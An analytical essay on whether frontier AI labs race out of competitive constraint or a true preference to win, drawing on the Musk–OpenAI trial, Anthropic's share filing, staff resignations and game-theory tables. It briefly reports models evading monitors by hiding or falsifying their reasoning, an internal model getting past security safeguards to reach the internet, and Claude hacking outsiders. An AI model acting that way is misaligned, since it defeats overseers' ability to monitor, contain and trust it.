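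The most revealing entries in Brockman's diary are about money. In 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's side presented such entries as proof that the founders meant to enrich themselves from a charity. OpenAI said that Musk's lawyers had taken the entries out of context, and that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company, with himself in charge and holding most of the shares. Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* similarly reports that Musk left in 2018 after failing to persuade the others to merge OpenAI with Tesla or to create a for-profit company under his leadership. Arguing for the merger in February 2018, Musk wrote that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google".

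At the three-week trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion, the Miami Herald reported. Musk asked for more than $150 billion in damages, which he said he would give to OpenAI's non-profit. Semafor quoted Musk as saying that Altman "stole a charity" and OpenAI's lawyers as calling the suit "a case of sour grapes" over the success of ChatGPT.

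The trial ended without a finding on anyone's motives, so neither side can cite the result as proof of what the founders wanted. According to Fortune (2026), the court had to consider whether the founders' messages to Musk had created a charitable trust, and whether Altman and Brockman had violated it. But after two hours the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

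The papers establish that money and control mattered to OpenAI's founders, alongside a fear of Google that seems sincere. That weakens any account of the founders as idealists who competed only reluctantly, but it doesn't establish the critics' conclusion that developers cut safety because they want to win. The founders were arguing about who should own and run the company, not about which precautions to drop, and a man who wants a billion dollars may still refuse to endanger the public for it. The emails also can't show what the founders would have done if Google had held back, since they never expected it to.

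The evidence is also lopsided. The lawsuit exposed the private thoughts of OpenAI's founders, including Elon Musk, who now runs xAI. It exposed far less about the founders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who may have written equally embarrassing things in private.

### What the companies did, compared with what they said

The critics' fourth premise rests on the observation that AI companies' policy changes nearly always favour the business. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all of which had once banned military uses of their models, gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence work. Several companies also loosened their safety policies over the same period, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The critics think a company that regretted the race would sometimes have made changes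 that went against its business interests.

The most prominent version of this complaint appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and employees, of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and of lobbying for rules that served its own interests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center also criticised Anthropic over the share sale, for presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it.

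More than 1,000 people signed, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Tegmark signed, as did Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. But so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Critics on Verdon's side tend to suspect that Anthropic exaggerates the danger to burden its competitors. The investor David Sacks meant this when he accused Amodei of "regulatory capture" in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in August.

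The signers include people who think AI is extremely dangerous and people who think the danger is overblown, and the two groups fault Anthropic for incompatible reasons. The thousand signatures show that many people distrust the company, but not that all of them think it cuts safety in order to win. Some signers also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, has advised xAI.

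The charges vary in strength. The word "quietly" is unfair because Anthropic published its reasons for the February change at length. The charge about investors is broadly accurate, but it fits both explanations, because a company racing only out of fear would also have to tell investors why it expected to succeed. The most serious point is the contrast between warning and racing, which the statement's preamble also applies to Anthropic's rivals, describing them as "racing to build superintelligence." The signers singled out Anthropic because it claims to be different, not because they found its rivals safer.

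Amodei had answered much of this a month earlier, in his reply to Calvin. He listed things Anthropic had done in the past year that hurt its business, including strict biological safeguards, refusing to sell to companies based in China, a clash with the US Department of War and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that they did, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases. The list refutes the strongest form of the fourth premise, that the company always does what is best for business. But it does not show that Anthropic would give up its position at the frontier, because nothing on the list required that.

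Calvin's list of complaints includes a comment he attributed to Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this remark and two other items on the list better. But the remark is close to what the race-to-the-top strategy implies, and in making it Anthropic plainly said that it wants to be first.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

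Jacob Coxon worked on training models at OpenAI and then, for about four months, at Anthropic. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon gave a different explanation for each company. In passages reprinted in CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he is right, they underestimate the danger, which is different from being constrained by competition or preferring to win over all developers being careful. At Anthropic, he wrote, people understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. On this account, they do want to win, but for a reason that has little to do with money.

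In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If Coxon is right, Anthropic's staff feel a real constraint but exaggerate it. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is hard to call his warning a stunt to raise their value, although he still holds shares in OpenAI.

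Hubinger replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here", and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. So Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and the lack of a plan, but disagreed about whether the company was behaving irresponsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

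Observers drew opposite conclusions. Stanciuc saw a trap in which everyone believes the risk is real but nobody can stop alone. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) noted that Amodei had also told CNN he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, and argued that if everyone accepts the danger, the remaining dispute "is about who gets to hold the wheel".

That inference is too quick, because a company in an assurance game would also accept the danger and keep building. But believing in the danger does not rule out ambition either. The ambitious developer in the earlier example preferred to race alone until the risk passed 25%. A developer that valued winning as highly could accept Hubinger's minimum figure of 10% and still prefer to race alone.

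### Wanting to win for the sake of safety

Anthropic's defenders can concede that the company wants to win but argue that it wants to win so that AI will be safe. Whether that counts as true preference depends on what the company would do if its rivals were careful.

Suppose a developer cares only about avoiding a catastrophe. It thinks its own AI would have a 5% chance of causing one if it takes care and a 10% chance if it races. It trusts its rival much less, and puts the rival's figures at 25% and 40%. If only one developer races, it wins. Otherwise each has an even chance of winning.

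| Outcome | Risk of catastrophe, in this developer's opinion |
|---|---|
| Both take care | (5% + 25%)/2 = 15% |
| Only it races | 10% |
| Both race | (10% + 40%)/2 = 25% |
| Only it takes care | 40% |

A developer with a low enough opinion of its competitors will rank outcomes as an ambitious developer does, even if it has no interest in money or glory. Its first choice is to race while its rival is careful, and its second is for both to be careful. It has a true preference for winning, because it would cut its own precautions even if its rival held back.

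This developer does differ from a greedy one in what could change its mind. If it learned that a careful rival's AI carried a 10% risk instead of 25%, it would put the risk of joint care at 7.5% and would rather cooperate than race alone. It would switch once the rival's figure fell below 15%. Inspections could therefore win it over, but only if they showed that the rival's precautions work, not just that the rival is making an effort.

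A developer that competes only for the sake of safety should be willing to let a more careful company win. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. It has not done this for any project so far. Perhaps it has never thought a rival careful enough, but a company that wants to win can always find a reason to reject its rivals.

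Most of those who hold this belief must be wrong, because at most one company can be the most careful. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google, Anthropic's did not trust OpenAI, and Musk came to trust neither. Hendrycks, whom Constantin quotes, warned against this kind of conviction when he commented on the November statement, describing a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". If every developer distrusts the others as much as the one in the table does, they are all in a prisoner's dilemma, even if each of them wants only to prevent a catastrophe.

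## Other explanations: low estimates of risk, self-serving belief, selection and divided companies

Competitive constraint and true preference both assume that a company acts like one person who sees the danger, judges its rivals fairly and then chooses. But the company's leaders may think the danger is small, or may have talked themselves into a convenient view of their rivals. Competition may have driven out the companies that behaved differently. Or the people inside a company may want different things, so that the company has no single preference.

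### Developers who think the danger is small

In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal asked Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity. He called the idea "complete B.S." A company run on that view would consider expensive precautions a waste of money and skip them, whatever its rivals did.

Suppose a precaution costs a company 1% of its value and removes 90% of the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the company. Even a selfish company should pay for it if the risk is above about 1.1%. A company that puts the risk at 0.1% will turn it down whether or not it has rivals.

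A developer that thinks the danger is small will carry on as before once it has a secure lead, which neither main explanation predicts. A constrained developer with a secure lead should become more careful because competition no longer prevents it, and an ambitious one should do the same because it has already won and has little to gain by taking further risks. A frightening accident should change the behaviour of a developer that thinks the danger is small, even if its rivals ignore the accident.

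Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The delay doesn't prove that OpenAI had underestimated the danger, since a company that had always feared such an accident might have done the same.

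LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, and his view was never the company's official one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns". Developers today more commonly hold that the danger is real but that good precautions can deal with it. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote of AI's risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Yet he has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

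The two statements are compatible, because the higher figure includes the risk of bad choices by other companies and governments. But someone who holds both views can easily conclude that most of the danger comes from other people. A company that thinks this may see no shortfall in its own conduct, even while it warns the public about the industry.

Outsiders sometimes agree that the present danger is low. In his October post about Anthropic, Mowshowitz noted that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had questioned the methods of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. However, the most serious warnings concern more capable models that nobody has built yet.

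A low estimate of risk is a better explanation for a company making only weak promises than for it breaking a strong one. A company that thought the danger was small had little reason to promise a pause, unless it wanted the good publicity. If it withdrew the promise because its estimate had fallen, it would probably say so. Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its policy in February 2026, but a lower estimate of the danger was not one of them.

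### Beliefs that are both sincere and convenient

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be reasonable. They look for supporting evidence and accept the conclusion only if they can find enough to persuade a neutral observer. In one of her experiments, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Men, whom the article did not threaten, showed no such difference.

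It is convenient for an AI executive to believe that rivals will press on whatever his company does. If he wants to win, this belief lets him see himself as a reluctant competitor. He can reach it without lying to anyone, by judging evidence against it slightly more harshly than evidence for it.

Suppose an executive thinks a rival is equally likely to take care or to race. He then hears one piece of good news, which is three times as likely if the rival is careful, and one piece of bad news, which is three times as likely if the rival is racing. If he weighed both fairly, he would still put the chance that the rival will take care at 50%. But he suspects that the good news is public relations, and treats it as only 1.5 times as likely if the rival is careful. His odds that the rival will take care fall from 1:1 to 1.5:3, or a 33% chance. A second such pair lowers the chance to 20%, and a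 third to 11%.

After the first pair, an executive with the constrained developer's ranking would already race, believing the evidence left him no choice. His rivals' response might then seem to confirm that belief.

In *Mindful Economics* (2016), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole describe beliefs as something like assets. A flattering belief makes people feel better and can keep them motivated, but it also leads them into mistakes. People therefore deceive themselves most when the belief benefits them a lot and the mistakes do them little harm. An executive who is wrong about his rivals is in roughly this position, because the public would suffer most of the harm from an unnecessary race.

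Such an executive is sincere, so it is more useful to ask how his belief responds to evidence. If the constraint explanation is right, he would notice evidence of a rival's restraint as readily as evidence of its recklessness. If the preference explanation is right, his belief makes no difference, since he would race anyway. If the belief is self-serving, he should explain away ambiguous evidence, such as a rival's press release, but accept evidence that he can't explain away, which might include an inspector's report.

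Another sign would be disagreement between people who have the same information but different stakes. A researcher with no shares in the company should then be more willing than an executive with many shares to believe that rivals would slow down. Experiments on how people use excuses test related ideas under better conditions than are possible inside a company.

Amodei's conviction that a safety-minded company must be at the frontier may be an example of self-serving belief. In his October reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, he called this "one lesson I've learned repeatedly". Anthropic trailed OpenAI in its early years, so he may well be able to compare being behind with being at the frontier. But the belief also suits him as the head of a frontier company. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy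 Institute, makes a broader complaint about Silicon Valley "echo chambers" in which people really think their work is for the good of humanity and might not ask the right questions about it.

A company can more easily deceive itself about its precautions when it is unsure how safe its models are, and that uncertainty may soon grow. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned might decline as a result.

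An executive who expects AI companies to keep racing may be right, even if the belief is convenient, because several of them are racing now. Money doesn't fully explain the belief either, since Altman held a version of it in 2015, before OpenAI existed, although he already wanted to start an AI project. Critics also have reasons to prefer some conclusions, so an accusation of bias is weak unless the accuser can also point to evidence that the other side has misread.

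### Why the surviving companies look ambitious

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Before long, only the cars on that road are still moving, and an observer might think their drivers had planned well. Alchian argued that businesses can likewise survive because they happened to do what was profitable, so economists can predict how the survivors behave without knowing what any of them intended.

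Selection among AI companies works through money, staff and computing power. Suppose careful companies grow by 50% a year and careless ones by 100%, and that each group starts with half the industry. The careful companies' share would fall to 19% after five years and 5% after ten. The industry would then look as if its companies had always wanted to race, even though none of them had changed its mind or broken a promise.

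Selection also works on people. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The episode shows that directors who get in the way of a successful company can quickly lose their power over it. The exact reasons for the dismissal remain contested, so this was not simply a case of careful directors losing to a careless executive.

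If selection is the explanation, the founders' original motives should be a poor guide to how their companies behave now. Companies with very different founders should become more alike, and replacing a chief executive should make little lasting difference. If preference is the explanation, a replacement could make a lasting difference, because the new chief executive might not care about winning.

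If people who wanted to slow down have left or lost influence over the years, those who remain may turn down even a good agreement for companies to slow down together. Through this selection, competition can produce leaders who truly prefer to win, even if the founders did not.

Anthropic could survive a bad quarter, which gives some idea of how strong the pressure is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It also brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

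Anthropic might not survive a long pause. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at $750 billion, nearly six times its cash. These payments are spread over years, but some agreements require a minimum payment regardless of demand, and failing to meet one obligation could trigger defaults on others. Customers can cut their spending relatively quickly. Investors also judge the company against its rivals. Mowshowitz describes revenue growth of 45% in three months as disappointing.

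The strongest evidence against selection is the success of Anthropic, the frontier developer best known for caution. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court panel upheld the designation in September. The company still held the largest share offering on record in November. Competition evidently allows a company to keep some principles that lose it business, at least if it stays at the frontier.

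The frontier developers are also few and young. Alchian's argument works best when there are thousands of businesses and many of them fail, and so far no frontier developer has failed because it was too careful.

### Companies whose members disagree

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful models can be released safely. Researchers have found these models difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models hide their reasoning or write down a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. The report is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies.

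The employees disagree about what to do. Some think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. They also debate whether to keep the best models for internal use only. Several employees feel that executives no longer appreciate how serious the risks are, and employees who understand the dangers fear that executives will put profit first.

In response, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The report shows that there is serious disagreement, but not how many people are on each side. Its sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist.

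A company divided in this way may have no consistent preference. The table shows three equal-sized groups of employees, each with a sensible ranking of the options in the Axios report.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to sell the model | Release it | Keep it internal | Stop training |
| Fears misuse by outsiders | Keep it internal | Stop training | Release it |
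| Fears the model itself | Stop training | Release it | Keep it internal |

The third group prefers release to internal use because it thinks a secret model is just as dangerous and harder for outsiders to check. Two of the three groups prefer release to internal use, two prefer internal use to stopping, and two prefer stopping to release. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

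The order of the decisions then determines the result. If the company first chooses between release and internal use, release wins but then loses to stopping. If it first chooses between internal use and stopping, internal use wins but then loses to release. AI companies do not decide such matters by staff vote, but the same thing can happen when different committees decide one after another. An outsider who saw only the final decision would be wrong to treat it as what "the company" wanted.

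If this explanation is right, a company's conduct should change when authority moves from one group to another, even if its rivals and the danger stay the same. The company should also contradict itself more than a united one would. According to Calvin's list of complaints, Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back. That could be a sign of internal disagreement, but a united company could also change its mind about a letter.

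### Who has the final say

Anthropic can't easily argue, as another company's chief executive might, that the law forces it to put profit first. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI".

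Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference to Ortutay with Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. He said the offer was so far above the company's estimated value that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing it, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken those doubts into account.

The duty allows directors to give up profit for safety but does little to compel them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors balance the two, and courts generally accept an informed decision if the directors have no personal interest in it.

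OpenAI's formal rules are stricter. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its non-profit foundation, which appoints the directors. In agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI accepted that on safety and security questions its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. But the 2023 board also had formal control and still could not enforce its decision.

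Anthropic's main internal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic told investors that directors chosen through the trust would be a majority of the board. The trust directly elects three of the seven directors and shareholders elect another three, so that majority depends on the seventh. The trust nominates this director, but Ortutay reports that nobody can appoint or remove them without the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control.

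The trust was in a stronger position before the share offering. In October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted four board seats that the trust could fill by itself, one of them vacant (*Anthropic's corporate structure*). The vacancy left the board evenly split between the trust's directors and the others, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

Anthropic's seven co-founders now hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees who doubt that the models are safe therefore have some formal power, but their special shares carry votes only on certain matters.

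The divided-company explanation therefore fits some of these developers better than others. It fits OpenAI in 2023 well, when the board, staff and investors wanted different outcomes. It fits Meta less well, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. Anthropic's staff may be deeply divided, but seven people who have worked together for years hold most of the power, so it is reasonable to ask what those seven want.

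### What Anthropic told its investors

US securities law makes a company liable for misleading statements in the document it files before a share offering, so Anthropic had a stronger reason to be accurate there than in a blog post. But the law also encourages companies to list everything that could go wrong, because shareholders can't easily sue over a risk the company disclosed. The roughly 90 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing are therefore weak evidence that the company considers any particular risk likely.

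Anthropic's description of the conflict between profit and safety is more informative. Mills's October article reports that Anthropic said its success depends largely on developing the best frontier AI. The company admitted that capabilities might then "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that it also called its existing safeguards against misuse "incomplete". Having disclosed these risks, Anthropic can't later say that the conflict surprised it.

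The filing is vaguer about the gravest danger. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not use appropriate safeguards. Mowshowitz complains that this avoids stating the company's own view. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, either of which investors would have had reason to dislike.

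By his reading, Anthropic also told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. This is weak evidence of competitive constraint, because a company selling shares would present its most ambitious plan as a necessity whether or not it was one.

Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic would not pace AI development by itself, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. But five weeks after the filing, and eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model until at least January. Either Anthropic was willing to do more than it had told investors, or it changed its mind after the filing.

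## Would someone else do it anyway, and would that be an excuse?

Who holds power inside a company matters little if the company's decisions make no difference. Developers often defend themselves by arguing that if they held back, someone else would build the same thing. This replacement argument works only if a rival would reach the same capability at nearly the same time and with no more care, and if the company's restraint would not change what the rival does.

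*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) advises mathematicians who hear the argument to replace "someone else will" with "someone else might", because a substitute may be hard to find, take a long time to recruit or do the work less well. The primer adds that the argument is logically equivalent to saying you will do the job if everybody else refuses, which sounds absurd when the job is building a nuclear bomb. The equivalence holds in formal logic, but the person making the argument is predicting what would happen after a refusal, and restating that prediction doesn't refute it. The argument should be judged by who the substitutes are and how quickly they could take over.

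### How soon a rival would get there

If any one of the leading AI companies dropped out, at least one other would very probably reach the same capability. In early 2025, Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, had joined them. In August 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) described an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" facing growing competition from Chinese models that could do many of the same coding tasks. A month later, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) named the four biggest labs as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

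Many of the challengers are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table collects estimates of how far behind open-weight and Chinese models are. The estimates come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), *Open-weight models* and other trackers by the research group Epoch AI, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks.

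| Models | Time behind the best closed or American models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model (Chinese), December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
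| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open models on public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open models on private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The real gaps are probably wider than the smaller figures. Raschka compared only publicly available models, and noted that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic, for example, had its Mythos-class models for about four months before their general release. Developers can also tune their models to public benchmarks, which may be why open models do better on those than on private ones. The gap may also grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) could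 leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

A deeper problem with using these figures to support the replacement argument is that they measure how quickly others follow a leader that has already gone ahead. A follower can copy the leader's methods, train on its outputs and point to its success when raising money. If the leader had stopped, the follower would have had to do more of the work itself. So even where the measured lag is four months, the same capability could have taken much longer to arrive without the leader.

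The claim about timing is strong for one company but much weaker for all of them together. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI or Google would probably match its models within months. If all four big labs stopped, the next developers would start well behind and have nobody to follow. Yet each of the four can count the other three among those who would do it anyway.

### Whether the substitute would be as careless

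If a leading American company dropped out, its most likely replacement would be another leading American company with a broadly similar safety policy. Open-weight developers are further behind, but their models are harder to control because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

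Companies often claim that whoever took their place would be worse. That holds only if a single rival is both close behind and less careful. A company can easily cheat by combining the speed of its nearest rival with the recklessness of a more distant one.

If one company holds back and an equally careful rival builds the model later, the delay may still make it safer. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about how powerful AI might go wrong. But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

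### Whether restraint would change what rivals do

Rivals do respond to releases. Google hurried out a chatbot after ChatGPT, and by Raschka's count several flagship open-weight models matched the best closed models of two to six months earlier. Rivals have also copied written safety policies and moderately expensive safeguards. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay on pacing at 10 a.m. By 7 p.m., Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed it, though endorsing an essay is much easier than matching a long delay.

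One company's restraint could also affect its rivals even if it doesn't inspire them to follow. In the standard race model, when one of five teams with an enmity of 0.5 leaves, the other four raise their safety level from 0.4 to 0.5. But the company that leaves gives up customers and researchers, and a careless rival may gain them and move faster.

Anthropic can't easily claim that its restraint would have no effect, because its "race to the top" argument for staying at the frontier is that its conduct changes what other companies do. It could reply that rivals imitate a careful company only as long as it doesn't fall behind. That is reasonable, but it is a much narrower claim than saying that restraint makes no difference.

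### Whether racing is even in a company's interest

People who make the replacement argument usually assume that racing pays off, so no rival could be expected to give it up. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questions this assumption. She imagines chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their play doesn't make it a chess tournament, and anyone who came to win has chosen a bad strategy. Likewise, the fact that many people are building AI very fast does not show that speed is the best selfish strategy for any of them. She compares them to rival cities, each struggling to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies do the same, without knowing whether the horse contains treasure or soldiers.

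The distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing great risks on others and not trying to negotiate. Both justifications hold only if the incentives really favour racing. Grace argued in TIME in 2023 that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. Whether a company should race then depends on factors such as how much safety it gains by going slower, how bad it is to come second and how much the danger rises when another party speeds up.

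In the earlier two-developer tables, racing was always the best reply to a rival that raced, but it need not be if a loss of control ruins the winner too. Suppose a rival will race whatever happens, and has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI if it races alone. A company deciding whether to join the race values winning safely at 100, coming second to a safe winner at *v*, and a loss of control at 0. If it joins, it wins half the time, but the extra hurry raises the risk of a loss of control to *r*.

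Holding back is worth 0.8*v*, and racing is worth (1 − *r*)(100 + *v*)/2, so racing stops being the best reply when *r* is greater than 1 − 1.6*v*/(100 + *v*).

| Value of coming second | Value of holding back | Racing stops being the best reply when the risk passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 72 | 24% |
| 60 | 48 | 40% |
| 10 | 8 | 85% |

A company that wouldn't much mind coming second should stay out of the race if joining would raise the risk from 20% to 25%. A company that dreads coming second does better to race even if that raises the risk to 80%, although everyone else would face that risk too.

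If a second racer did not increase the danger, *r* would stay at 20% and racing would be better for any *v* below 100. The selfish case for racing is therefore strongest if one more racer makes no difference, which is what people who make the replacement argument claim.

None of this proves that AI companies are making a mistake. Many well-informed people are racing, which is some evidence that they have something to gain. But they are partly following one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

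### The China version

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a blunt case for racing China on 8 September 2026, in remarks that Axios quoted: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead, he added, "nothing else matters". Taken literally, this makes coming second as bad as losing control of AI, so *v* in the example above would be 0, and racing would be the best reply at any risk short of certain disaster.

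Amodei took a more moderate position four days later. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies' lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. He agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him arguing that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent and, if no disaster followed, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

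The two men start from the same premise, but Amodei's conclusion follows better from it, because a country that is ahead can slow down for a while without losing its lead, even if its rival never slows down.

Suppose that the American lead is seven months and that Chinese developers continue at full speed. American companies could work at half speed for 14 months, or at four-fifths speed for 35 months, before China caught up. Either way, they would reach a given capability no more than seven months later than at full speed. Amodei's extra year or two is longer than that. But if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, they would slow down too, and the lead would last longer.

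Amodei proposes extending the lead and eventually seeking an agreement. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that he called for tighter controls on advanced chips, distillation and access to model weights. He also told CBS on 13 September that all sides should eventually agree on a speed limit, though he didn't know whether this was possible. President Trump opposed any slowdown the same day, arguing that whoever wins AI wins. Two days earlier, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson had responded to American comments about China by objecting to what she called smears and saying that China wanted AI to develop for good.

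Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks even an extended lead would be far too short. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He thinks it should resume only if negotiation fails and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

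Lifland also estimated the delay from some smaller measures. Amodei has proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. By Lifland's median estimate, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's voluntary version, a 14-day wait, would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The estimates are very uncertain, but all these delays are shorter than a three-month lead over China. Fear of China therefore can't explain why American companies have not gone at least a little further, though fear of one another might.

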